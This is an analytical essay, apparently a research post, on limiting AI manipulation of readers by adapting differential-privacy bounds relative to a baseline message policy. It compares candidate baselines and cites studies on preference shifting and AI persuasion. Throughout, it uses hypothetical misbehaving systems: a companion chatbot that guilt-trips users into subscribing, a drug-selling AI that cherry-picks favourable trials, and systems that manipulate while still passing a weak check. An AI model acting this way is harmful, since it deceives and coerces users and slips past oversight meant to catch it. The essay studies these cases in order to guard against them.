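A system could copy B 99% of the time and say anything the other 1%. It would satisfy the bound with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, because the probability of any set of messages is at most 0.99 times its probability under B, plus 0.01. The 1% could include the most manipulative text anyone could write for this particular reader. Vadhan therefore interprets δ as an upper limit on the probability of catastrophic failure and insists that it be negligible. A service that sends a million replies a day with δ = 10^−6 may still send one unrestricted reply a day on average.

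δ matters more when the reader has more to lose. Suppose a reader can lose at most K pounds. Applying the bound to every possible size of loss shows that the reader's average loss under M is at most e^ε times the average loss under B, plus δK. For example, suppose savers lose £10 on average under B and can each lose at most £50,000. With ε = ln 2 and δ = 0, their average loss under M can be up to £20. Raising δ to 0.001 allows up to another £50, compared with the £10 added by the doubling.

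The same policy can satisfy the guarantee with different pairs of ε and δ, and accepting a larger δ allows a smaller ε. If the bank's M has to stay within a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the framed reply exceeds its limit by 0.18 − 0.135 = 0.045 and the alarming reply by 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005, so the smallest workable δ is their sum, 0.05. If ε = 0, which reduces the allowed factor to 1, the smallest workable δ is 0.10.

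By a theorem in Vadhan's tutorial, the guarantee means that we can set aside 5% of each policy's probability so that what remains stays within the factor of 1.5. In the example, we set aside 4.5 percentage points of M's framed replies, half a point of its alarming replies and 5 points of B's plain replies. The remaining probabilities, scaled up to total 1, differ by a factor of at most 1.5. The guarantee does not mean that 95% of M's replies stay within the factor, because M sends a framed or alarming reply 20% of the time, and each kind is twice as likely under M as under B.

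A developer might drop ε and promise only that no outcome's probability rises by more than δ. In privacy, Vadhan shows that this promise fails whether δ is small or large. If δ is below 1/(2n), where n is the number of records, then changing the records one by one can turn any database into any other while shifting each outcome's probability by less than 1/2 in total, so the output depends too little on the data to be useful. If δ is larger, the promise no longer rules out the earlier algorithm that publishes a random person's record.

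The first half of the dilemma disappears for messages, because the bound compares M only with B and there is no chain of other policies to link. A system that almost always copies its baseline is as useful as the baseline. The other half remains, because an additive limit of δ = 0.01 lets the probability of a disaster rise from one in a million to about one in a hundred. The limit on the ratio protects people from large increases in the probability of very rare outcomes, but only if δ is smaller than the probabilities that matter.

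### Guaranteeing less by assuming more about readers

The messages "The museum closes at five" and "The museum closes at 5 p.m." fail the bound completely, although hardly anyone reacts differently to them. A developer who finds the bound too strict can limit the guarantee to readers who respond similarly to similar messages.

To make this precise, the developer needs a distance d between messages and a number L for how sensitive readers are to it. For every reader in the class, replacing one message with another at distance d multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(Ld). Now suppose that we can pair M's messages with B's, giving each message its correct probability, so that no two paired messages are more than D apart. The paired messages then change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(LD). Averaging over the pairs gives

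Pr[h(M) ∈ S] ≤ e^(LD) · Pr[h(B) ∈ S].

The policies no longer need to overlap, because the two museum sentences are very close in meaning. If the pairing fails with probability δ, the right-hand side increases by δ.

The smallest possible D is called the ∞-Wasserstein distance. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) uses it to hide which of two secrets is true. A curator finds the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the true answer under the two secrets, then adds random noise in proportion to it. As *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (2020) explains, this keeps the odds of the two secrets from changing by more than a factor of e^ε in either direction. The developer of an AI adds no such noise to its messages and instead assumes that readers' reactions are already unpredictable enough to blur small differences between them.

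A weaker assumption about readers gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose replacing a message with another at distance d changes the probability of any outcome by at most Ld, with no limit on the ratio of the two probabilities. The relevant measure is then the average distance between paired messages, minimised over all ways of pairing M's messages with B's. This average can be far smaller than the largest distance. If M copies B except for one reply in 1,000, which is 50 units away from anything B would send, the largest distance is at least 50, but the average is at most slightly above 0.05 when B's own messages are close together. The average is therefore unsuitable for rare disasters, for the same reason that a purely additive limit is.

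A restricted class also brings back questions that the original bound avoids. Someone has to choose how to measure the distance between messages. Counting changed words doesn't work, because "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Never take these tablets with alcohol" differ by little more than one word but give opposite instructions. A distance based on meaning has to reflect which differences matter to people, so the developer again needs psychology. The class also excludes the criminals who have agreed on "five" as their signal, because they react very differently to two nearly identical sentences.

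Some of these exclusions are less serious than they appear. Song and colleagues show that a privacy guarantee designed for one set of adversaries weakens only slightly for an adversary whose beliefs are close to that set. A similar result for readers follows from the definition. If a reader outside the class always has outcome probabilities within a factor of e^Δ of those of some reader inside it, then replacing one reader with the other changes each side of the comparison by at most a factor of e^Δ. The guarantee therefore holds for the outside reader with ε + 2Δ in place of ε and e^Δ·δ in place of δ. A small misjudgement about readers weakens the guarantee only slightly, but this result doesn't cover a reader with a prearranged signal, who isn't close to anyone in the class.

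A more awkward problem is that the guarantee may not extend beyond the first reader. Su points out that post-processing can increase Wasserstein distances, since a later step can turn small differences into large ones. A reader who becomes slightly more worried after one message than after another may stay within the limits of the class, then talk to a relative who reacts dramatically to that slight difference. The original bound also covers the relative's reaction, because the reader and the relative together form another human model.

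*Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy* (Chaudhuri, Imola and Machanavajjhala, 2019) studies this problem by limiting a privacy adversary to a fixed class of functions, such as linear functions. Its guarantee survives further processing if applying the processing and then the adversary's function amounts to a function in the class. The benefit of this restriction depends on the noise. For a standard method that adds Laplace noise with ε = 1, limiting the adversary to linear functions lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average measure of privacy loss, from 0.37 to 0.23. For Gaussian noise, the same restriction does not change that measure.

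Chaudhuri and colleagues also find that releasing an exact value gives no finite protection even against linear adversaries, because a linear function can be arbitrarily steep and so can magnify any difference. Likewise, assuming that readers respond in a simple way isn't enough, and the guarantee also needs the limit L on their sensitivity.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) presents a model of an AI that can only give advice, with a different restriction on the class of people. At each step, the person follows the advice with some probability c and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. No message can therefore change the probability of any action by more than c. In the terms used here, every possible system satisfies the bound for this class of people, with silence as the baseline, ε = 0 and δ = c.

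In this case the guarantee follows from the restriction alone, and Oberman proves that a per-message check based on it never rejects anything. Messages can also raise c, even when they recommend what the person was already going to do. By design, the model excludes people who draw their own conclusions from advice, such as a driver who hears a suggested turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

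Information theory describes the same effect more generally. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) uses a contraction coefficient, which measures how much of the difference between two distributions survives a noisy channel. If a reader is noisy enough, any M looks close to any B. A developer who assumes such readers makes a claim about people, as in the earlier attempt to define a normal reader, and learns nothing about the system.

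Experiments narrow the class of human models the most, because averaging over participants amounts to using a single model that picks a participant at random and reacts as they would. Across nine studies with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues compared the effects of talking with an AI model that had a covert goal and of reading static information cards that also favoured one side. A system that satisfies the bound for every human model also satisfies it for this one. Satisfying it for this one doesn't guarantee it for the rest, since a message that ruins one participant in 10,000 barely changes the average.

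### Where the analogy with privacy fails

Differential privacy compares databases that differ in only one record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith contrast this with the more ambitious comparison between using the data and not using them. Under that comparison, any informative study will change some adversary's conclusions by more than a little, as their example of the insurer and the smokers illustrates.

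Comparing an AI message with silence is like the ambitious version, since the whole message is present in one case and absent in the other. The same is true if the baseline is a message that lacks the information that makes M's reply useful. Switching from an absolute guarantee to a comparison therefore doesn't by itself make a worst-case promise achievable. Privacy researchers also needed the two sides of the comparison to differ by very little, which happens almost automatically in a database of many people.

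The limit in differential privacy loosens with each additional record that changes, so the output of a study with a million records can depend heavily on the data as a whole, even with ε = 0.1. Vadhan notes that the definition stops being useful once ε falls below 1/n, where n is the number of records. A single AI message resembles a database with one record, so a small ε restricts all the information it could report. If B answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, M can give the correct answer at most about 55% of the time.

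Vadhan also cautions that differential privacy is impossible when an analysis aims to act on a specific individual in the data, such as by finding a candidate for a drug trial. AI replies usually have a similar aim, because they are meant to help one person with one question.

In differential privacy, a useful result can come from the other people's records, which both datasets share; for messages, the usefulness must come from what M and B have in common. A system that copies B exactly satisfies the bound with ε and δ both zero, and is as useful as B. When ε and δ are small, M can be only slightly better than B for any reader, because the bound limits increases in good outcomes as strictly as increases in bad ones. The developer therefore needs a baseline that is already useful to read.

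## Choosing the baseline message

A good baseline must be safe as well as useful, since the bound allows M to have any effect B has. Researchers studying AI agents, recommender systems and coercion have also had to choose baselines, but little of their work concerns messages, so it needs some adapting here.

### Silence and neutral text

Silence is usable as a baseline only if the bound covers a restricted class of readers. It seems natural because it represents a world in which the AI did nothing, but it has no overlap with any message. If the bound must hold for every human model, M can therefore send a message with probability at most δ. Even for a restricted class of readers, the bound rules out any message that greatly changes what people do compared with silence.

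Silence can also be harmful. Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain and asks whether it can wait until morning. A system that never replies meets the bound with ε and δ both zero, even if the person dies at home. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that doing nothing is not always a safe policy for an AI agent.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in which a passer-by demands an exorbitant payment to save a drowning swimmer, though the rescue would be easy. The swimmer is no worse off than if nobody had come along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the demand might not count as a threat unless refusing to help would violate the swimmer's rights.

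The meaning of silence in a chat isn't obvious. *Low impact agency* (2023) gives an empty string as an example of an AI doing nothing, but a person who asks about chest pain and gets a blank reply may take it to mean that nothing is wrong.

A fixed neutral text, such as a refusal with an emergency number or a short encyclopedia entry, avoids some of this harm. But M can then send that text and, for the class of all readers, almost nothing else, because other wordings do not overlap with it. Somebody also has to write the text, and the order they choose may affect how readers react. An entry on nuclear power, for example, must put either the accidents or the low emissions first.

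### The user before the conversation

Another option is to compare users with how they were before the conversation, but this treats all learning as a violation. It can also give an AI a reason to interfere with other influences. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) studies agents that lose reward for moving the world away from its starting state, and finds that they also try to stop changes they did not cause. Similarly, a chatbot trained this way might earn more reward by keeping its user away from the news.

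*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tried this comparison alongside a more promising one. Recommender systems choose the posts or videos in a person's feed. Training one to maximise engagement over a long period gives it an incentive to change what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues name a few changes they trust, called safe shifts, and measure how far a recommender takes people away from them, rather than trying to define a bad change.

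Their first safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences, which they call a "very crude" proposal. Their second is the natural shift, which is how the user's preferences would have developed without the recommender's influence. Ideally, they would observe someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect such data, so they substitute a recommender that picks items at random.

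The measure of distance from a safe shift compares how much a user values the items they chose under the recommender being tested with how much the same user would have valued those items under the safe preferences. A large gap suggests that the recommender has led people to like things they would otherwise have disliked.

They tested the idea on simulated users because researchers cannot observe a real person's preferences directly. The simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle, and every user's tastes start near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably when their tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting their tastes toward those directions. The table gives the average total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences. "Short-term" recommenders consider only the next choice.

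| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement, but with items that users would have valued at about zero under their initial preferences and below zero under their natural ones. The penalised versions aimed to maximise all three columns with equal weight. In the long-term case, this greatly improved the second and third columns. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%, though the paper describes the loss as slight.

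Those improvements are unsurprising, since the training rewarded them directly. The method also worked without access to the users' true preferences, which is more informative. When Carroll and colleagues trained long-term recommenders on a user model learned from past choices, the penalty raised the true sum of the three values from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

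These results come from a simulation designed so that recommenders would benefit from changing people's preferences, and the paper warns that real people are more complicated. The random recommender also influenced its users, shifting their tastes in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders, so calling this baseline "natural" is somewhat misleading. Chatbots have no close equivalent, because a random string of words isn't a reply, and a reply picked at random from a database usually wouldn't answer the user's question.

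### Life without the AI

Later work found problems with both kinds of safe shift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) works through small examples of people whose preferences an AI can change. In one, a therapy chatbot meets Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot serves his initial preferences, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would eventually have questioned them himself.

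An AI that serves natural preferences leaves room for Charlie to change, but it can still exert unwelcome influence. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it without encouragement. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to become one, and he hates it.

The paper also considers forbidding all influence by requiring a person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have if the AI had taken no action. In the terms used here, this is a bound with ε = δ = 0 and silence as the baseline, for one model of the person. Under this requirement, doing nothing is the only policy that counts as optimal in most of the paper's examples.

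A different proposal drops the closeness requirement and allows the AI's behaviour only if every version of the person, before or after any possible influence, would like it at least as much as the AI's inaction. This could allow education or therapy that every version welcomes. But suppose an AI can turn Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories, into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them. Then, again, only inaction passes the test. The paper compares eight objectives and concludes that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

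A comparison with the AI's absence must also specify when the absence began. If it began before the first conversation, the baseline is a person who has never used the system. An agent compared with this baseline may try to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. For example, a tutor that has taught someone algebra could get closer to the baseline by confusing them again. *Low impact agency* adds that this kind of baseline does not account for the harm a reversal may do.

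The absence can instead begin just before the latest message. This stepwise baseline removes the system's reason to undo its past work, even when undoing it would be good. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that agents sometimes need to offset the delayed effects of their actions, and that a stepwise baseline cannot separate this from harmful offsetting. A chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose yesterday would have no reason to correct it today. A stepwise baseline also includes any effects the system has already had on the person, so small permitted changes can add up over a long conversation.

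### What the user would otherwise have read

Most people who ask a chatbot a question would otherwise have asked someone else or searched the web. If the baseline is what they would have learned that way, the AI can report ordinary news such as a cancelled flight, because the airline's website reports it too. But it could not give advice that the person would not have found elsewhere, which may be the main reason for using the system. The developer also has to estimate what each person would have read, since nobody observes it.

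This baseline gives the weakest protection to people with the worst alternatives. Suppose one person would have consulted a hospital's website and another a forum that sells miracle cures. A system could recommend the cures to the second person as often as the forum does and still comply with ε = 0.

A developer could use a typical reply, such as one from another company's model, as the same baseline for everyone. This permits common practice and forbids unusual replies, whether they are unusually manipulative or unusually good. It also cannot detect a fault that all the models share, so if every chatbot flatters its users, a flattering reply counts as typical and is permitted.

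### What the user would think after good deliberation

The baselines so far describe what people would actually have read or thought. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, instead uses the beliefs and choices people would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where they have been shown all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think about it. A statement is then deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from this baseline, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices.

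Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a used car is reliable and would endorse 50% after studying all the evidence. By this definition, a sales message that raises the estimate to 60% is not deceptive, because it leaves the buyer closer to 50% than before. A message that raises it to 80% is deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney does not assume that people reason well or draw the right conclusions. Researchers can therefore, at least in principle, put real people in these conditions and see what they think. A stricter ideal would require someone to decide which beliefs are rational, and an AI could use that judgement to justify paternalism, such as hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe.

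Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like Tarsney's include simple and less dangerous cases because they leave out what happens inside the system. On Berger's account, a system strategically deceives only if it has states that work like beliefs and desires, and in this sense believes that a claim is false, wants a person to believe it, and expects its behaviour to have that effect. This distinction matters more for finding systems that scheme than for limiting effects on readers, since an honest mistake and a strategic lie can do the same damage.

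Tarsney's standard differs from a baseline-relative bound because it depends on the direction of a change. A message may move someone a long way, provided it leaves them closer to the view they would endorse. The standard also describes a state of mind and doesn't provide a message policy B. If we treated all the evidence as one very long baseline message, no ordinary reply would overlap with it. We would therefore have to compare people's actual reactions, and could no longer check only the messages.

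To measure those reactions, evaluators would need to know what people believe before reading the AI's output, what they believe after reading it, and what they endorse after careful study. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and considers it unrealistic for every customised version. Tarsney suggests collecting such data once per generation of AI, then using it to train systems that add context to misleading statements.

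### An experiment with deliberative polls

Deliberative polls provide a ready-made approximation. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about policy proposals, give them balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the proposals in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then repeat the survey. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used the changes of opinion in four American polls from 2019 to 2023 as a standard for language models.

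The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, none of which was told to persuade. The study covered 65 proposals on 12 topics, such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbot design. Three quarters of the participants discussed a topic from the polls with their model, and the rest discussed travel.

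About 44% of those who discussed a poll topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a 10-point scale, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on the AI questions. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations, and this association was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). The researchers found no such association among people who talked about travel, so using a chatbot does not by itself explain it.

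Two processes can move the average person in the same direction but differ in how often they produce extreme views, which matters for a bound on every outcome. Deliberation lowered the standard deviation of participants' opinions by 0.13 points, while the conversations raised it by about 0.1, though this increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the conversations.

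Hewitt and colleagues found that all six models changed people's views, with no significant overall differences between their effects. Compared with a baseline made of the other models' replies, each model would therefore have appeared to have almost no influence. Deliberation is a more demanding baseline because it comes from outside the AI industry.

The poll is not a neutral comparison, however. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and the researchers concede that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". The study's standard comes from Western liberal democracy and American participants, and an AI could sometimes inform people better than the poll did. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend investigating large differences one by one.

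### What would have happened and what ought to have happened

Choosing between these baselines resembles an older problem about coercion. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a threat makes someone worse off than they would be in the "normal or natural or expected course of events", while an offer does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that all these words are ambiguous, because we expect some things from experience and others on moral grounds.

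Nozick gives the example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes two baselines for this case. The proposal is an offer compared with the statistical baseline (what normally happens) but a threat compared with the moral baseline (what ought to happen).

An AI system can exploit the same ambiguity. A companion chatbot might tell its user every evening how lonely it will be if they log off, then promise to stop if they subscribe. The promise improves the user's situation compared with the chatbot's usual messages, but it is blackmail compared with how a companion ought to treat people. If the developer's baseline is last month's version of the chatbot, which made the same complaints every night, the complaints also satisfy the bound with ε = 0.

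When the two baselines diverge, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr replied that if preferences matter in those cases, they should matter in every case. But people can prefer almost anything. Many workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so under Gorr's rule their employer's ordinary warning about shirking seems to become coercive. A chatbot user might likewise prefer a baseline in which the chatbot always agrees with them.

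Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline, on which a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. This fits the cases of the slave and the lonely chatbot, but someone has to decide what people are owed. Comparing a message with B let us avoid defining manipulation, and a moral baseline brings back much of the dispute over that definition. Wertheimer also accepts that different questions can call for different baselines.

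David Zimmerman's baseline is especially useful for AI. Suppose an employer offers someone stranded on an island a job at starvation wages. The job is better than destitution, but the employer is also preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman would compare the offer with the situation the stranded person would be in if the employer weren't interfering. Similarly, an AI provider that has driven better sources of advice out of business should not be able to use the poor sources that remain as its baseline.

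Some philosophers avoid baselines. Joel Feinberg looks at how much pressure a proposal puts on a person's will, and Joan McGregor looks at the difference in bargaining power. Comparing messages can miss the difference McGregor describes, since the same advice may be harder to refuse when it comes from a system the person depends on for work or company.

For AI messages, a developer can separate measuring ε from justifying the baseline B. Measuring ε requires a baseline that produces actual messages, so B must be a real system or text. Whether B deserves to be the standard is a moral question, and a small ε doesn't show that it does. For example, a developer could measure ε against the slave owner's proposed baseline, but a small result wouldn't justify using that baseline.

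### One baseline, an average or a set

Using several baselines might seem to reduce the risk of picking a bad one. The simplest way is to average them, so that B draws a reply from one of ten policies, B₁ to B₁₀, with equal probability. But the average is at least a tenth as likely as any one of the ten to send a message from a given set T:

Pr[Bᵢ ∈ T] ≤ 10 · Pr[B ∈ T].

M can therefore always copy the worst of the ten policies and still satisfy the one-sided bound with ε = ln 10 (about 2.3) and δ = 0. A smaller ε gives more protection. Suppose the worst policy sends only messages that the other nine would never send. These messages make up 10% of the average's replies, so with ε = ln 2 they can make up at most 20% of M's.

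Another rule would require M to be close to at least one member of the set. This is weaker than averaging, because M could copy the worst policy in the set and still satisfy the rule with ε = 0. M could even copy a different policy for each user.

The strictest rule is to require closeness to every member. In the two-sided form with δ = 0, this is possible only if the baselines already resemble one another. For any two of them,

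Pr[B₁ ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M ∈ T] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[B₂ ∈ T].

The first step uses the fact that B₁ is close to M, and the second uses the fact that M is close to B₂. The same argument works in the other direction, so B₁ and B₂ must be within 2ε of each other.

Even that may not be enough. Suppose a patient can have surgery or physiotherapy. B₁ recommends surgery 80% of the time and physiotherapy 20%, and B₂ does the reverse. Their probabilities for each treatment differ by a factor of 4, so B₁ and B₂ are within 2 ln 2 of each other. To stay within a factor of 2 of both, M could recommend each treatment at most 40% of the time. Those probabilities add up to only 80%, so no M can meet the bound. The smallest ε that allows a suitable M is ln 2.5, and M then recommends each treatment half the time, favouring neither even though each baseline strongly favours one.

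One manipulative baseline can distort an average of the ten, but if M must stay close to every baseline, the least useful one limits what M can say. If one always stays silent, for example, M must be silent too when δ is zero. A compromise is to limit each message's probability under M to e^ε times the third-highest probability that any of the ten gives it. Two manipulative baselines could not then make a message permissible by themselves, and seven silent ones could not block it. The baselines must agree enough for these limits to add up to at least 1 across all messages. The compromise also offers little protection if the ten share their faults, as the similar effects of the six models on opinion suggest they might.

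### Drift, and who should choose

A baseline that starts out fair can become unfair if AI messages change what people write and believe. Suppose each year's system must stay within ε of the previous year's, with δ = 0. After n years, a message can be up to e^(nε) times as likely as it was at the start. With ε = 0.1, that is about 7.4 times after 20 years. Replies that promote a fringe theory could rise from 1% to 7% of the total while the system passes every annual check.

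Freezing the baseline prevents this drift, but the frozen text goes out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant information had changed in the few years since the latest poll, and they expect many of their remaining questions to need new polls soon. A developer could instead freeze the procedure and hold a new deliberative poll every few years, but earlier AI systems would still have helped form the participants' opinions. People who never use chatbots wouldn't be a clean comparison either, since they read articles that AI helped write and talk to people who do use chatbots.

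Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues note that once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he asks for more conspiracy theories, so a developer who regularly updates the AI's model of his preferences may only confirm the damage.

The developer is the most convenient choice to set the baseline but has the clearest conflict of interest, since a slanted baseline makes a slanted product look harmless. Tarsney raises a similar worry about governments. If the law required systems that add context to AI statements, we would need strong assurances that they were trained in a politically neutral way, for instance on feedback from a random sample of the population. Otherwise, Tarsney would let people choose among systems from companies, governments or charities.

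Letting users choose the baseline respects their different values, and some proposals for auditing social media rely on user choice. It works best when the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing. Someone who wants blunt criticism of their poetry can reasonably pick a blunt baseline. A parent who asks about vaccines is also deciding for a child who had no say in the baseline, so the case is stronger for a public body to set the baseline, using the same evidence that the deployed system has.

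## Whether true and informative messages are allowed

Whether an honest system can comply with the bound depends on the evidence behind the baseline. Suppose a patient asks whether an ineffective drug works. A baseline based on no information about the drug gives the answer "it works" half the time. A truthful sender who has read the trials but is slightly fallible says "it works" 5% of the time. A seller who has read the same trials says "it works" 50% of the time.

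| Sender | "It works" | "It doesn't work" | Largest factor from the uninformed baseline | Largest factor from the truthful sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10 |
| Truthful sender | 5% | 95% | 10 | 1 |

The seller passes with ε = 0 against the uninformed baseline. The truthful sender says "it works" only a tenth as often as the baseline does, so it needs ε = ln 10 (about 2.3) in the two-sided form. The one-sided form limits only messages that are sent more often than in the baseline. The truthful sender's only such message is "it doesn't work", which it sends 1.9 times as often, so it needs an ε of about 0.64. The seller therefore looks safer in both forms. If we use the truthful sender as the baseline, the ranking reverses, and the seller needs ε = ln 10.

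Any baseline that ignores the facts causes the same problem. If M stays within ε of such a baseline in the two-sided form, with δ = 0, whether or not the drug works, then no message can change a correctly reasoning patient's odds that the drug works by more than a factor of e^(2ε) in either direction, however good the trials are.

### Keeping the facts and changing the aim

An informed baseline has the same evidence as the deployed system but lacks the suspected aim or targeting. In the drug example, the truthful sender is an informed baseline. With ε = 0.1, M could then recommend a useless drug at most about 5.5% of the time, but it could still endorse a working drug 95% of the time if the truthful sender does. M's messages can depend heavily on the facts and still stay close to B's, because B's messages depend on the facts in the same way.

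To make this general, we can write the message policy as M(x, a, w). Here x is the set of facts available to the system, a is its aim, and w describes the recipient's weaknesses, such as loneliness or a habit of trusting confident people. The repaired rule requires that, for all facts x, all aims a and a′, all weaknesses w and w′, and every set T of messages,

Pr[M(x, a, w) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x, a′, w′) ∈ T] + δ.

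The rule compares the AI's message with the baseline message given the same facts, so it doesn't limit how the message changes when the facts change. Its limit on the difference between the two messages also applies to any reader's reactions, because of post-processing.

This rule uses Dwork's definition of differential privacy, but counts two situations as neighbours if they differ only in the aim or the weaknesses. The message can still depend freely on the facts because the developer chooses not to vary them between neighbours. A differentially private study can likewise report that smoking causes cancer, though it can do so because its population is large. No published work on AI appears to state the rule in this form.

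The rule also has an advantage over using a baseline from another company's model. Both sides of the comparison use the same system, so the rule allows a discovery that only this system could make, provided the system would report it whatever its aim. Methods that require several models to agree tend to lose such answers.

Tschantz and colleagues support carrying the definition over in this way. They argue that researchers have found uses for differential privacy outside privacy because those researchers "are really trying to limit effect sizes". They also observe that differential privacy with ε = 0 is identical to noninterference, which in computer security means that no information flows from a given input to a system's output. If ε and δ were both zero under the repaired rule, nobody could learn anything from the message about who was paying for it, beyond what the facts themselves suggest.

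Their causal reading also affects how an evaluator should make the comparison. Companies whose drugs work probably have more enthusiastic sales teams. Enthusiastic sellers would then send more favourable messages than reluctant ones, even if enthusiasm had no influence on what they wrote. An evaluator who compared real sellers would mistake this association for an effect of the aim. The evaluator should instead take one system with one set of trials, edit only the aim, and see how the message changes. This requires access to the system, but no knowledge of how aims and facts are correlated in the world.

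An aim can also influence the message through the choice of evidence. Suppose a seller runs ten trials and gives the AI only the three that went well. An evaluator who edits the AI's aim but leaves those three trials unchanged may find that the message stays the same, so M passes with ε = 0. Ada's genes likewise reached the survey by two routes. An AI agent that searches the web before it replies creates the same problem on its own, because its aim can shape its search terms. The evaluator of such an agent has to change the aim before the search begins and count the choice of evidence as part of the agent's behaviour.

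### True messages that harm or mislead

The repaired rule does not prevent harm from true information. If a stalker asks where a former partner lives, a system whose only aim is to answer would give the address. The address depends only on the facts, so M can give it and still comply with ε = 0. The same is true of a fatal dose, or of the closing time that the two criminals need. A developer needs separate rules about content to handle dangerous information.

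Selective truths are harder to deal with. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) formulates the mathematical problem of deciding whether a persuader can select from a set of facts so that a listener believes some claim with at least a certain probability.

Suppose a trial favours a drug with probability 75% if the drug works and 25% if it doesn't, and three out of ten trials favour it. A patient who initially gives the drug a 50% chance of working should lower that to about 1% after seeing all ten results. A patient who starts with the same belief but sees only the three favourable results, all reported truthfully, will raise it to 96% if they don't suspect that any results were left out.

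The repaired rule catches this selection if the system would have reported all ten trials without the seller's aim, but not if every sender would make the same selection. If medical journals published only the three favourable trials, or everyone in the trade leaves out the unfavourable ones, the patient ends up at 96% whatever the sender's aim. M then complies with ε = 0, just as a flattering chatbot complies when the baseline also flatters.

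Wojtowicz proves that the persuader's problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but no fast method always finds one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is hard because facts interact, so each new fact changes what the others imply. Wojtowicz suggests that this helps explain why people accept a ready-made argument even when all the facts in it are public, since finding a different reading of those facts may take far more work than checking the one they were given.

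The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't protect readers in easy cases. The ten trials, for example, don't interact, so the seller only has to pick the favourable ones. But the theorem suggests a reason to prefer a comparison to an absolute rule. An auditor would have to solve the hard problem to certify that no selection of a system's facts could push a reader past some level of belief, but wouldn't have to solve it to compare what the system selects with and without the aim.

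### Fitting the message to the reader

The rule as written would prevent much helpful tailoring. The developer can easily fix some of this by counting a reader's language, background knowledge and medical needs among the facts. M can then warn a pregnant reader about a risk to the baby without giving everyone else the same warning.

Characteristics that are both a need and a weakness, such as fear, are awkward for the rule. Suppose a kind doctor begins with reassurance for 80% of frightened patients and 20% of calm ones. Fear makes reassurance four times as likely, so with δ = 0 the doctor breaks the rule for any ε below ln 4 (about 1.4).

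The developer could instead vary only the sender's aim, comparing a doctor and a drug seller who face the same frightened patient. The seller would pass by offering reassurance as often as the doctor does, but would fail by telling frightened patients that only this drug can save them, because the doctor wouldn't say that. This version doesn't limit how a well-meaning sender uses people's fears. A developer worried about that could keep the limit for a few characteristics that almost never justify different advice, such as a tendency to give in when someone asks repeatedly.

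How much protection would a ban on tailoring add? For political persuasion, probably not much. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant talked with a model whose instructions were to win them over to a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three kinds of personalization:

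- They added the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons the participant gave for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with these details and nine more, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

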